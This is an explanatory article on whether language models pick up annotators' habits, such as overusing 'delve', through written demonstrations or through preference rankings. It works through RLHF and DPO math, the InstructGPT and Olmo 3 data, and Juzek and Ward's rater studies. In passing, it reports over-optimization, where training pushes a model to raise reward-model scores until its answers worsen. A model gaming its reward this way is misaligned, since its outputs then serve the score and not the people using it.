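# Do annotators leave their mark on language models by writing examples or by ranking answers?

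## How annotators' writing and annotators' rankings enter a model

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, most of it from the internet, until it can plausibly continue almost any passage. The result is called a base model. It can continue a story or a news report, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further, and for this they have hired people called annotators or labelers.

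Annotators write full answers to prompts, called demonstrations, which the model learns to imitate. They also judge which of two answers to a prompt is better, and each judgment is called a preference comparison. Usually a model wrote both answers. Training on demonstrations is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Training on comparisons, by whatever method, is called the preference stage, and it normally comes after SFT.

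Finished models sometimes show features that seem to belong to a particular group of people, such as a favoured word, a formal register or a set of opinions. A feature that comes from who the annotators were is an annotator fingerprint. The best-known possible example is the word "delve", which some writers trace to annotators in Nigeria. A developer who wants to remove a fingerprint has to know whether it came from writing examples or ranking answers, since new raters will not help if the demonstrations caused it. The two jobs also act on a model through different mathematics, so they can leave different traces.

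### One team, both jobs

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how annotators wrote examples and ranked answers for OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI started from the base model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. These contractors wrote the demonstrations, ranked the models' outputs and carried out the main evaluations of the finished product, while a separate group who produced no training data served as a check. Because the same pool did both jobs, a trace of it in the final model could have come from either the demonstrations or the rankings.

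To pass the screening, applicants had to flag sensitive text and rank answers much as the researchers would, and write careful answers to delicate prompts. The researchers also asked them which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The screening favored people whose judgment resembled the researchers', which should have made the annotators' own tastes show somewhat less in the rankings, but it probably did less to reduce differences in their vocabulary.

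Ouyang and colleagues describe the group as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. By nationality, 22% of the respondents were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe accounted for about 5% each, or one person. No respondent was Nigerian, but about half the team did not answer, so the team may still have included a Nigerian contractor.

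The amounts of data differ a good deal between the stages:

| Stage | Training prompts | Prompts by contractors | Prompts by customers | What the contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

For SFT, the contractors wrote the answers and nearly nine in ten of the prompts. The answers were short, averaging 38 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) on contractors' prompts and 88 on customers' prompts. All the demonstrations, including validation data, come to roughly 620,000 tokens, about the length of a handful of novels. This total overstates the amount of independent writing, because the researchers often made several training examples from one instruction by reshuffling the sample questions and answers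 that came with it.

There were more comparisons than demonstrations. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so 33,207 prompts produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before ties were removed. Most of the ranked answers came from models that had already gone through SFT, so the contractors were mostly judging text that their own team's demonstrations had helped to shape.

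The researchers wrote the annotators' instructions for both writing and ranking, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model follows the researchers' preferences as well as the annotators'. A habit that appears in all the demonstrations may therefore come from the instructions rather than from the annotators.

### What a model learns from demonstrations

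A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The product of these probabilities along an answer y is the probability of the whole answer given the prompt x, written p(y | x). SFT changes the model so that the demonstrations become more probable. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, write the loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as possible, in this way:

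SFT loss = − average of log p(y | x) over all demonstrations

The loss is lowest when the model's answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations. For example, suppose a fraction f of the demonstrations contains a particular word and the model uses that word with probability q. The part of the loss that depends on q is −[f log q + (1 − f) log(1 − q)]. Setting the slope to zero gives f/q = (1 − f)/(1 − q), whose only solution is q = f. If 1% of demonstrations contain a word, a well-fitted model uses it in about 1% of its answers to similar prompts.

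A model can learn an expression from demonstrations without anyone having to like it. Suppose one of 40 contractors writes a fortieth of the demonstrations and uses a regional expression in 40% of them. The expression then appears in 1% of all demonstrations, or about 127 of InstructGPT's 12,725. A model that fits the demonstrations perfectly will use it at that rate, even if every other contractor finds it odd, and whether the base model used it in 5% of its answers or in 0.01%.

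In practice, the fit is rougher. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 passes over the data because the longer training gave answers that people preferred, even though the loss on unseen demonstrations began to worsen after one pass. A model trained this way has partly memorised its examples. With only about 13,000 demonstrations, the base model's tendencies also persist where demonstrations are scarce.

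### What a model learns from comparisons

A comparison contains none of the annotator's own prose. To learn from it, developers need a theory of how a preference between two answers arises, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, the reward r. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

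P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Developers fit a second network, the reward model, to the annotators' comparisons so that its scores predict their choices. The gap between two answers' scores, r(A) − r(B), is the natural logarithm of the predicted odds that annotators prefer A to B, so two answers with equal scores are each preferred half the time. Adding ten points to every score would change no prediction, which makes the zero point arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues fixed it by shifting the scores until the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

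The language model then practises against these scores. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Left alone, the procedure would drive the model towards whatever strange text happened to score best, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before the preference stage. The training maximises

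average reward − β × (distance from the reference model)

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution. Write ref(y | x) for the reference model's probability of an answer. For each answer, the objective averages r(x, y) − β log[p(y | x) / ref(y | x)]. A little algebra turns that expression into −β log of the ratio between p(y | x) and ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Its average is highest when the two quantities in the ratio are proportional to each other, and so the best model is

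new(y | x) = ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

with Z(x) there only to make the probabilities add up to one. In words, the new probability of an answer is its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The InstructGPT researchers added one more term, which kept the model good at predicting ordinary internet text, so their version does not have exactly this solution.

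Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), another way to reach the same optimum. DPO rearranges the formula to express the reward through the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, then trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

### A worked example

As an idealised case, suppose a word appears in 1% of the reference model's answers. Suppose also that raters comparing an answer with the word to one without it choose the one with the word 60% of the time, and that the two kinds of answer don't differ in any other way that affects the reward.

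Suppose raters prefer an answer containing a certain word to an otherwise identical answer without it 60% of the time, and the model initially uses the word in 1% of its answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the word adds ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 to an answer's reward. If β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 0.1, optimizing for this reward multiplies the odds of the word by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58. The odds rise from 1:99 to 58:99, so the word now appears in about 37% of answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same raters' own writing would instead reproduce the rate at which they use the word.

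The result depends heavily on β, because the multiplier equals (0.6/0.4) raised to the power 1/β. With β at 0.5, the odds slightly more than double, and the word reaches 2.2%. With β at 0.02, InstructGPT's setting, the formula predicts the word in practically every answer. But the formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion on a perfect reward model, and real runs stop well before that. Even if raters chose the word only 55% of the time, it would reach 7% at a β of 0.1.

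Whether a reward model can detect a preference for a word also depends on how often the word appears. When 1% of answers contain the word, only about 2% of random pairs set an answer with it against one without it. In 200,000 pairs, that makes about 4,000 relevant comparisons, which is plenty for detecting a 60-40 preference. If the word appears in one answer out of 10,000, the same 200,000 pairs would include only about 40 such comparisons.

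A word with zero probability in the reference model stays at zero, because zero times any factor is zero. In practice, a language model gives every token some tiny probability, but a word at one in a million would rise only to about 58 in a million, and raters are unlikely to see it in the first place.

Since the reference model is normally the SFT model, comparisons adjust a model that demonstrations have already shaped. Demonstrations could raise a word's probability from nearly zero to 1%, and comparisons could then raise it to 37%. Both groups of annotators would have contributed, but an observer could not tell how much each had contributed from the finished model alone. A stage checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved between training stages, would show how much each stage had changed the probability.

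### Models as writers and as raters

InstructGPT's demonstrations and rankings came from people. In more recent pipelines, models do much of this work, and the clearest documentation comes from projects that publish their data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes one such project, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before answering, went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples. Many of the prompts came from people, including real users' conversations with chatbots, but models, not annotators, wrote the demonstrations it learned to imitate. For programming problems, the developers had Alibaba's QwQ-32B write up to 16 solutions to each prompt and kept those that passed automatic tests written by another model, GPT-4.1. QwQ-32B also answered prompts with precise formatting rules, and a program discarded the answers that broke them.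 DeepSeek R1 wrote the chat and safety answers.

The preference stage used no raters either. For each of 200,000 prompts, the developers took one answer from Qwen3 32B and one from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B, and counted the larger model's answer as the winner. They report an experiment on a development model whose average benchmark score was 70.3. Further SFT on the larger model's answers lowered the score to 64.5, while DPO with those answers as winners and the smaller model's as losers raised it to 72.9. The model could no longer improve by imitating the larger model's answers, but it could still learn from how they differed from the smaller model's.

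The version of Olmo 3 without long reasoning also uses some judgments, again made by a model. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), its DPO data contain 125,000 pairs that set a large model's answer against a small model's, along with pairs for which GPT-4.1 picked the winner and loser from a pool of 23 open models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose experiments reused this recipe, gives totals of 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs. This reverses the balance in InstructGPT, which had more pairs than demonstrations. The Olmo 3 recipe has more than 160 times as many demonstrations as InstructGPT, but fewer pairs than even the lowest estimate for InstructGPT.

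Pairs of this kind also weaken the rule that an unused word stays at zero. In the textbook case, the reference model writes both answers, so raters can only choose among words it already uses. In Olmo 3's pairs, other models wrote the text, and DPO raises the probability of the winning answer whatever words it contains. If a word appeared only in the larger model's answers, it would always be on the winning side, and the Bradley-Terry reward gap would have no upper limit. In practice, how far the word spread would then depend on the length of training. The reinforcement learning that follows also departs from the formula, because the developers dropped the KL penalty. In that stage, programs check the answers to mathematics, code and formatting tasks, and a Qwen3 model grades the chat answers.

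Models that act as annotators also leave traces, which developers have had to filter out. The Olmo 3 team removed demonstrations that mentioned other AI developers, as well as reasoning with too many Chinese characters or with Chinese political values. Some of the machine-written training data for an earlier model in the family mentioned a date cutoff, the point at which a model's knowledge ends. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) connects those mentions with a model that invented cutoff dates and opened its answers with the stock chatbot phrase "As an AI language model...". The developers filtered the examples out for some of the later versions.

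Human annotators can also influence a model indirectly. Where they contributed to the training data of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, their habits could pass into the answers these models wrote, and from there into Olmo 3. A model could therefore pick up a turn of phrase from people who never worked on it and who wouldn't appear in a list of its annotators.

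## The claim that "delve" came from Nigerian annotators

In late March 2024, Jeremy Nguyen of Swinburne University in Melbourne pointed out how often ChatGPT used the word "delve". The word was also spreading through medical papers, apparently because researchers were writing with ChatGPT. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, measured the change in abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical research. "Delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words in 2020 and 14.38 times per million in the first months of 2024, almost 70 times as often.

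In April the investor and essayist Paul Graham wrote on X that he had noticed "delve" in an email about a new project, and he took the word as a sign that ChatGPT had written the email. The post drew more than ten million views and many objections from Nigerians, who said the word was ordinary in their formal English. The writer Elnathan John complained that Nigerians had English forced on them and were now being told that nobody uses "delve" in real life. According to Pulse's *Nigerians blast American influencer for claiming ‘delve’ is only used by ChatGPT*, another user explained that Nigerians often say it when they address a formal gathering. Graham replied that formal language usually gets in the way in emails and essays, which shifted his complaint from who wrote the text to its style. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay reported on the harm such suspicions do, including the journalist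 Ruona Meyer's account of an AI detector flagging a paragraph her brother wrote on the spot in class.

### What Hern argued

This quarrel was about who uses "delve". Alex Hern's (2024) Guardian column of 16 April, *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, connected the word with the people who train the models.

Hern explains that a raw language model needs RLHF to become a usable chatbot, and he uses the term broadly. Testers question the model and give feedback, sometimes with a thumbs up or down and sometimes by writing an example answer for the next step of training. The work takes hundreds of thousands of hours, so AI companies send it to parts of the global south where English-speaking workers are cheap. Hern adds that Nigerians use "delve" much more in business English than people in England or the United States do. He concludes that the workers "provided examples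 of input and output that used the same language", and that ChatGPT therefore writes slightly like an African.

Hern describes annotators both writing examples and ranking answers, but in his conclusion he mentions only writing. An example of input and output is a demonstration, meaning a prompt with its answer. Hern gives no figures for Nigerian usage, and his only evidence about the workers is a quotation about Mophat Okinyi, a former content moderator for ChatGPT in Nairobi, Kenya.

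People who repeated the argument often described the annotators' job differently. Willison, in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, a blog post that borrows the column's title, explained that annotators compare a model's responses and vote for the best, and asked whether they were teaching models to favour Nigerian English. He called this "a pretty solid theory", but it is about ranking answers. Juzek and Ward attribute to Hern a hypothesis about "human evaluators who provide fine-tuning data", which blurs the distinction between ranking answers and writing examples. On LinkedIn, Rohit Aggarwal, a professor at the University of Utah, wrote that a large pool of Nigerian annotators gave ChatGPT "key inputs", and wondered whether they had also made its emails so polite. Hern had claimed only that companies send the work to parts of the global south.

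By December 2025, the explanation could leave out the annotators altogether. *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* attributes "delve" to models training on essentially the entire internet, which includes a great deal of Nigerian English. If that were right, replacing the annotators would not remove the word.

### Who did OpenAI's annotation

Hern's argument requires that some of the people who wrote ChatGPT's demonstrations were Nigerian or shared Nigerians' vocabulary. Little has been published about OpenAI's annotators, and what has been published doesn't point to Nigeria. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which describes an earlier OpenAI project, reports a survey of 21 of the project's labelers, of whom 45% were American and 30% Filipino. Ouyang and colleagues found no Nigerians in their survey of InstructGPT labelers.

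*WebGPT* (2021) describes a model that answers questions using a web browser. Its demonstrations and comparisons came from 10 contractors from Upwork and 46 from Surge AI, a data-labelling company. Five people produced about half the data, so one prolific contractor's favourite words could matter more than the group's nationality.

OpenAI (2022) described the annotation work for ChatGPT but did not say who did it. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data. The trainers had model-written suggestions, so some of the prose in these conversations may not have been their own. Trainers also ranked alternative answers. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build their models, OpenAI has given no further information about its annotators for GPT-4 and later work.

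No known source shows that the annotators who wrote example answers for ChatGPT, or those who ranked its answers, were mostly Nigerian. OpenAI doesn't name its outsourcing partners, so outsiders can't rule this out either.

OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's overuse of certain phrases to trainers' preference for longer answers that look more comprehensive, and to over-optimization, which means training a model to raise its reward-model scores so far that its answers get worse. This explanation concerns ranking more than writing. But OpenAI's example was ChatGPT's habit of restating that it is a language model trained by OpenAI, which has nothing to do with dialect.

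The best-documented African workers on ChatGPT labelled harmful text rather than writing or ranking answers. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for TIME, Perrigo (2023) reported that OpenAI had sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing company. About three dozen workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, for take-home pay of about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Employees told Perrigo they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. The work began in November 2021. Sama cancelled it in February 2022 and delivered the last labels in March, eight months before ChatGPT's release.

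OpenAI used the labels to build a toxic-text detector that filters ChatGPT's output and helps clean training data. The Kenyan workers on this project neither wrote demonstrations nor ranked answers. A label such as "violence" contains none of the labeler's own prose, so ChatGPT could hardly have learned to write "delve" from it. Sama's workforce was in Kenya, Uganda and India, not Nigeria.

### Whether the word is especially Nigerian

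Juzek and Ward checked Hern's premise about usage in the International Corpus of English, which holds samples of English from different countries. They found no sign that "delve" or the other words ChatGPT overuses were especially common in any one variety, and concluded that their initial analysis did not support the dialect hypothesis. But the check is weak because most of the national samples contain only about a million words. A word that occurs once or twice per million would appear only once or twice in each sample, too rarely to rank countries by how often they use it.

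In *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, Ugwuanyi (2026) measured how often "delve into" appeared in NOW, a large collection of online news. The rate stayed between 1.47 and 1.69 occurrences per million words from 2018 to 2022, then jumped to 4.68 in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The highest rates were in Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, rather than in those of Nigeria or Ghana. Ugwuanyi takes this as evidence against Hern's claim.

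It does suggest that the word isn't distinctively Nigerian. But Hern compared Nigeria with England and the United States, and Nigerians could use "delve" more than the English or the Americans even if people elsewhere use it more still. News is also a different kind of writing from business English. Other researchers have since made the counts needed to settle the point, using comparable Nigerian and American text.

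The Asian figures also raise the possibility that "delve" came from annotators in countries other than Nigeria. Ugwuanyi quotes a reply to Graham from a user who thought that people in countries where English isn't widely spoken learn it from writing first, and so use more bookish words. If so, annotators from many countries could have introduced "delve". Many of the InstructGPT contractors who answered the survey were Filipino or Bangladeshi, although Ugwuanyi does not list either country among the heaviest users of the word.

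### Juzek and Ward's search for a cause

Juzek and Ward, a computational linguist and a philosopher of science at Florida State University, asked more generally why ChatGPT overuses certain words. To identify such words, they searched 26.7 million PubMed abstracts and found about 7,300 words whose use had risen significantly between 2020 and 2024. Starting with the largest increases, they collected 50 words, skipping any whose rise had an obvious explanation, such as "omicron".

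They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were significantly more common in ChatGPT's versions than in the originals. This step excludes words like "mash", which had become ten times as common although ChatGPT is not known to overuse it.

The list counts each form of a word separately, so "delve", "delves", "delved" and "delving" fill four of the 21 places. The rest include "intricate", "underscores", "showcasing" and "realm", so an explanation of "delve" alone doesn't explain most of the list. Word frequencies also changed quickly between models. From ChatGPT-3.5 to the newer GPT-4o mini, "delves" fell from 183 to 23 uses per million words, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. Juzek and Ward suggest that OpenAI may have intervened, that raters may have reacted to the overuse, or that their own method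 may have produced part of the difference.

They considered these causes, and could test some of them:

| Possible cause | What they could check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Word counts in scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia | Most of the words much rarer than in ChatGPT's abstracts |
| Fine-tuning data | National varieties of English, as an indirect check | No variety stood out |
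| Architecture and algorithms | Base and chat versions of the same model | Probably not the main cause |
| The request for scientific writing | Nothing | Open |
| Human feedback | The same two versions, and a rating study | Mixed |
| Other settings, such as the randomness of the output | Nothing | Open |

The list separates fine-tuning data from human feedback, which is close to the division between demonstrations and comparisons. But Juzek and Ward had no access to either kind of data for ChatGPT. They also couldn't see the base model's training text, so they used public collections as a stand-in for it. "Delves" appeared 3.2 times per million words in the abstracts of scientific preprints and less than once per million in news, Wikipedia and PubMed, compared with 183 times per million for ChatGPT. For "boasts", "realm", "surpasses" and "surpassing", at least one collection had a higher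 rate than ChatGPT, so ordinary training data might account for those four.

For the comparison of models they used Meta's Llama 2, because OpenAI offered no suitable base version of ChatGPT. They gave the human abstracts and ChatGPT's versions to Llama 2's base model and to its chat model, and measured per-word entropy, which is lower when a model finds a text easier to predict:

| Abstracts | Base model | Chat model |
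|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| Written by ChatGPT-3.5 | 1.633 | 0.886 |

The chat model predicted both sets better, and the improvement was larger for ChatGPT's abstracts. Some part of the training after the base model had moved Llama towards ChatGPT's way of writing. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that the 21 words may not be what made the difference, since the measure covers everything in an abstract. The chat model had also been through both SFT and RLHF, so the comparison can't show which was responsible, and they write that both might be important. In a 2025 Florida State University press release, *Why Does ChatGPT ‘Delve’ So Much?*, Ward goes further and says the result suggests that human preference data is a source of the models' word choices.

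### Asking people to choose

If raters caused the overuse, people comparing two abstracts should tend to choose the one with the overused words. Juzek and Ward tested this on 201 participants from India, recruited online. Little is public about who rates answers for AI companies, so they could only guess at a suitable group. The study had no Nigerian sample.

For each of the 30 test pairs, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote two abstracts of the same paper, one with at least three of the overused words and one with none. In half of these pairs, the first sentence of the abstract with the overused words contained a form of "delve". Pairs in which neither abstract had any overused words served as a baseline. Many participants failed attention checks or answered too fast, which left 607 of about 1,000 expected ratings on the test pairs.

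Across all test pairs, participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the overused words, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.174). When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, roughly 58% chose the version without the overused words, a statistically significant preference (p = 0.023). In the remaining pairs, about 52% chose the version with them, which is indistinguishable from chance.

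Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already knew "delve" as a mark of AI writing and distrusted it. If so, they would be a poor guide to the people who ranked answers before ChatGPT's release, when the word had no such reputation. The result also calls for caution because the researchers decided to analyse the "delve" pairs separately only after noticing how often ChatGPT had put the word in the opening sentence. They also think that forcing ChatGPT to include particular words made some abstracts worse, so participants may have been rejecting clumsy writing.

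The study was also too small to rule out the effect it tested for. With about 300 ratings in each half, the margin of error is nearly six percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a real preference of 55%. A preference that small can be enough to make a word several times as common. Juzek and Ward called for a follow-up, which they later ran.

They still consider ranking a plausible source. Companies often rely on underpaid workers under time pressure, and a hurried rater may judge an answer by its impressive vocabulary because that is quicker than judging its content. Raters of any nationality could spread "delve" this way without using it themselves. Hern's explanation requires annotators to have written the word in their own answers. That is plausible, but nobody has documented the particular pool of annotators he describes, and neither the Llama comparison nor the rating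 study can separate the effect of their writing from that of their rankings.

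## Base and instruct Llama compared, and 400 raters asked to choose

Juzek and Ward released their follow-up study in August 2025. Florida State University's *Assistant Professor Zina Ward's Work Discussed in Washington Post Opinion Piece* lists it for the proceedings of BIAS 2025, a workshop at the ECML/PKDD machine-learning conference. Juzek and Ward compared the words Llama used before and after Meta trained it to be an assistant. They then asked people who resemble the industry's raters to choose between abstracts with many of the words that had become more common and abstracts with few.

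Juzek and Ward conclude that "learning from human feedback" is at least partly responsible for the overuse. By this they mean RLHF and DPO, so their claim is about the preference stage.

### Llama before and after assistant training

Llama 3.2-3B comes as a base model, Base, and an assistant that Meta made from it, Instruct. Juzek and Ward had both models continue 9,853 PubMed abstracts and counted the words in the continuations. "Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in Base's continuations and 124.9 times in Instruct's, a 29-fold increase. Other researchers had already identified 32 words as typical of AI writing, and Instruct used 28 of them more often than Base did.

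This is better evidence than the Llama comparison in Juzek and Ward's first study, which measured only how easily Llama 2 could predict finished abstracts. Here the models wrote the text, and the counts show which words became more common.

The size of each increase is less certain. In about two million tokens from each version, "underscore" appeared only about nine times in Base's output and about 250 times in Instruct's. Chance can't explain a gap that wide, but Base's count is so small that the true increase could be anywhere from about 15-fold to 60-fold. The noun "radar" also rose 27-fold, though it isn't known as a word that chatbots overuse. Several of the abstracts were about radar, and Instruct's output stayed on that subject where Base's did not. Some of the differences between the two versions may therefore reflect how closely they follow a prompt.

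A more serious problem, which the first study shared, is that the assistant went through both SFT and the preference stage. According to *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, Meta's model card for the 1B and 3B versions, Meta trained the assistants in several rounds, each with SFT, rejection sampling and DPO. In rejection sampling, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developers keep the best as new demonstrations. Raters' preferences can therefore reach the model through SFT as well as DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the preceding generation, adds that models wrote many of the answers used for SFT.

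In slides for a January 2025 conference talk, Juzek and Ward listed fine-tuning and learning from human feedback as separate possible causes. But they labelled Llama Base as the model without human feedback and Instruct as the model with it, as if nothing else had changed. The second study describes the two versions the same way, as does the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*. It explains the work to journalists and describes a base model and then annotators who rank its outputs, with no step in between.

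### The same comparison in six model families

Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026) have since repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*. They gave the first halves of 42,000 PubMed abstracts from 2012 to 2021 to the base and instruct versions of six models: Falcon-3, Gemma-3, Llama-3.1, Mistral, OLMo-2 and Yi-1.5. The second half of each abstract showed how its human author had continued.

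They then took a 50-token passage from each text and recorded which words it contained. If H, B and I are the shares of human, base and instruct passages that contain a word, its score is

min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H)

The first term is positive only if the instruct model uses the word more often than both people and the base model do. The second term subtracts any overuse already present in the base model. For example, a word found in 10% of human passages, 12% of base passages and 20% of instruct passages scores 8 − 2 = 6 percentage points.

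"To", "these" and "this" scored highest, followed by words such as "furthermore", "additionally", "highlight" and "crucial". A rater is unlikely to choose an answer because it contains "to", so such words probably became more common as part of a wider change in sentence style. A model could learn that style by imitation or by being rewarded for whole answers written in it. The score also favours common words. Juzek and colleagues note that it may be less sensitive to a rare word whose use multiplies but remains low, which would include "delve".

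Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026), in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, used the same method to study the origins of the favoured words. With few exceptions, the instruct models used more nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs of French or Latin origin, such as "enhance" and "nuanced", and fewer of Germanic origin, than the base models. English speakers associate French and Latin words with formality, so the instruct models may be shifting towards prestigious language. The six model families come from developers in several countries, including the United States, France, China and the United Arab Emirates. A shift common to most of their models is therefore more likely to come from something the developers share than from the dialect of one annotator pool, although they may have used the same labelling companies or trained on text from the same chatbots.

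Ming and colleagues call their measure the Triangulated Preference Shift, but by "preference learning stage" they mean all the training after the base model that is meant to bring it closer to human expectations. They acknowledge that the measure cannot "disentangle instruction tuning from preference optimization", that is, SFT from the preference stage. The larger comparison therefore confirms that the words become more common after the base model, but like the Llama study, it does not show at which stage.

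### The choice between two abstracts

Juzek and Ward's experiment with raters is more specific to the preference stage. They recruited 400 people and limited recruitment to 29 countries, including Nigeria, Kenya, Bangladesh and the Philippines, because companies often hire raters in the global south. About 90% of the participants were from Africa.

Participants chose between two abstracts of similar length, one with many of the words that Instruct had used more than Base and one with few. There were 30 such pairs. In the 4,039 ratings left after exclusions, participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

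Juzek and Ward report that this preference is highly significant (χ² = 9.4, p < 0.01). The test rightly compares the result with an even split, but it treats the 4,039 ratings as independent, even though they cover only 30 pairs, with about 135 ratings each, and every participant rated several pairs. If the word-rich abstract in one pair were clearer for some other reason, most people rating that pair would choose it, and the test would count each choice as separate evidence of a preference for the words.

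Juzek and Ward fitted a mixed-effects model, which can allow for such differences between pairs and between people. They report an intercept of 0.524 with z = 33.20. The intercept is the estimated share of choices for the word-rich abstract, and z is its distance from a comparison value in standard errors. Dividing 0.524 by 33.20 gives a standard error of 0.016, which means that the comparison value was zero. The large z is therefore evidence only that people sometimes choose the word-rich abstract.

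If raters had no preference, the share would be 50%. The result is 52.4%, about 1.5 standard errors higher, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 49.3% to 55.5%. Under the study's model, the evidence for any preference is weak, though a preference of several percentage points is also possible.

The estimated differences between pairs explain much of this uncertainty. Juzek and Ward call the variance across pairs (0.006) low and the trend consistent, but the standard deviation is nearly 8 percentage points, three times the average preference of 2.4 points. If the pairs' true rates follow a bell curve, raters would prefer the abstract with fewer of the words in more than a third of pairs. The reported variance between participants is larger (0.104). If it reflects lasting differences in taste, it would add about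 as much uncertainty as the standard error already contains, even with all 400 participants.

### The pairs with "nuanced"

Participants chose the word-rich abstract in 46.6% of ratings when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% when it did not. These averages imply that about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word.

The pairs with "nuanced" also had the largest differences between the two abstracts in their use of Instruct's favoured words. If people liked these words in general, a larger difference should have produced a stronger preference, but the opposite happened. Juzek and Ward suggest that participants may have noticed "nuanced" and been put off by it, as seems to have happened with "delve" in their first study.

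Excluding the "nuanced" pairs raises the preference to 54.5%, which is more than two standard errors above an even split, even after allowing for differences between pairs. But Juzek and Ward had not planned to analyse any particular word and noticed the pattern only in the results. Removing the pairs that went against the hypothesis would naturally strengthen the support for it, so the higher figure needs confirming in a new experiment.

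Other habits of AI writing, such as particular sentence structures, might also have accompanied the favoured words and affected people's choices, as Juzek and Ward acknowledge. They matched the abstracts for length and found no obvious pattern of this kind when they looked through the pairs.

### Whether the preference has anything to do with dialect

The experiment had no comparison group, so a preference among its mostly African participants doesn't show that "delve" and similar words came from African annotators. British or American participants might have chosen the abstracts containing more of these words just as often, in which case the result would not be evidence about African English. To distinguish a group that chooses those abstracts 52.4% of the time from one with no preference, researchers would need roughly 6,800 ratings from each group, and more to account for repeated ratings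 by the same people.

Juzek and Ward do not claim that dialect is the cause, and they offer two other explanations. Raters tend to be young, and nearly all of the overused words were already becoming more common before language models existed. The models may have learned the preferences of a younger generation and accelerated an ordinary change in the language. The other possibility, also raised in their first study, is that hurried raters of any age or country take certain words as a sign of quality.

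Juzek and Ward suggest that developers recruit a more diverse group of raters or rebalance the comparisons afterwards. A more diverse group could help if the cause is age or dialect, but if the cause is hurried reading, new raters working under the same pressure would make much the same choices.

A preference for certain words also doesn't show whether annotators put them into the model by writing examples or by ranking answers. People who find "underscore" impressive when they read it may also use it when they write. Annotators with that taste could pass the word on through the examples they write, and a later experiment would still find that similar people prefer it.

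### Whether a preference this small could be enough

If the 52.4% preference is real and Meta's raters shared it, the formula for the optimum of the preference stage gives a rough estimate of its effect. For a rare word, training multiplies the rate of use by the odds that raters choose it, raised to the power 1/β. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which covers Llama 3.1, gives β = 0.1 for DPO, and Meta describes the training of the Llama 3.2 assistants as similar. The multiplier is therefore (0.524/0.476)¹⁰, or about 2.6, compared with the 29-fold rise in "underscore".

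| Share of choices for the wording | Basis | Increase at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 49.3% | Lower end of the confidence interval | 0.8-fold, a slight fall |
| 52.4% | Average over all pairs | 2.6-fold |
| 54.5% | Pairs without "nuanced" | 6-fold |
| 55.5% | Upper end of the confidence interval | 9-fold |
| 58.3% | Preference needed for the rise in "underscore" | 29-fold |

Even the upper end of the confidence interval is well below 29. The formula also starts from the model after SFT, whereas the count for "underscore" starts from Base. If the preference stage multiplied the word's use by 2.6, something else must have multiplied it by about 11, and the demonstrations are an obvious candidate.

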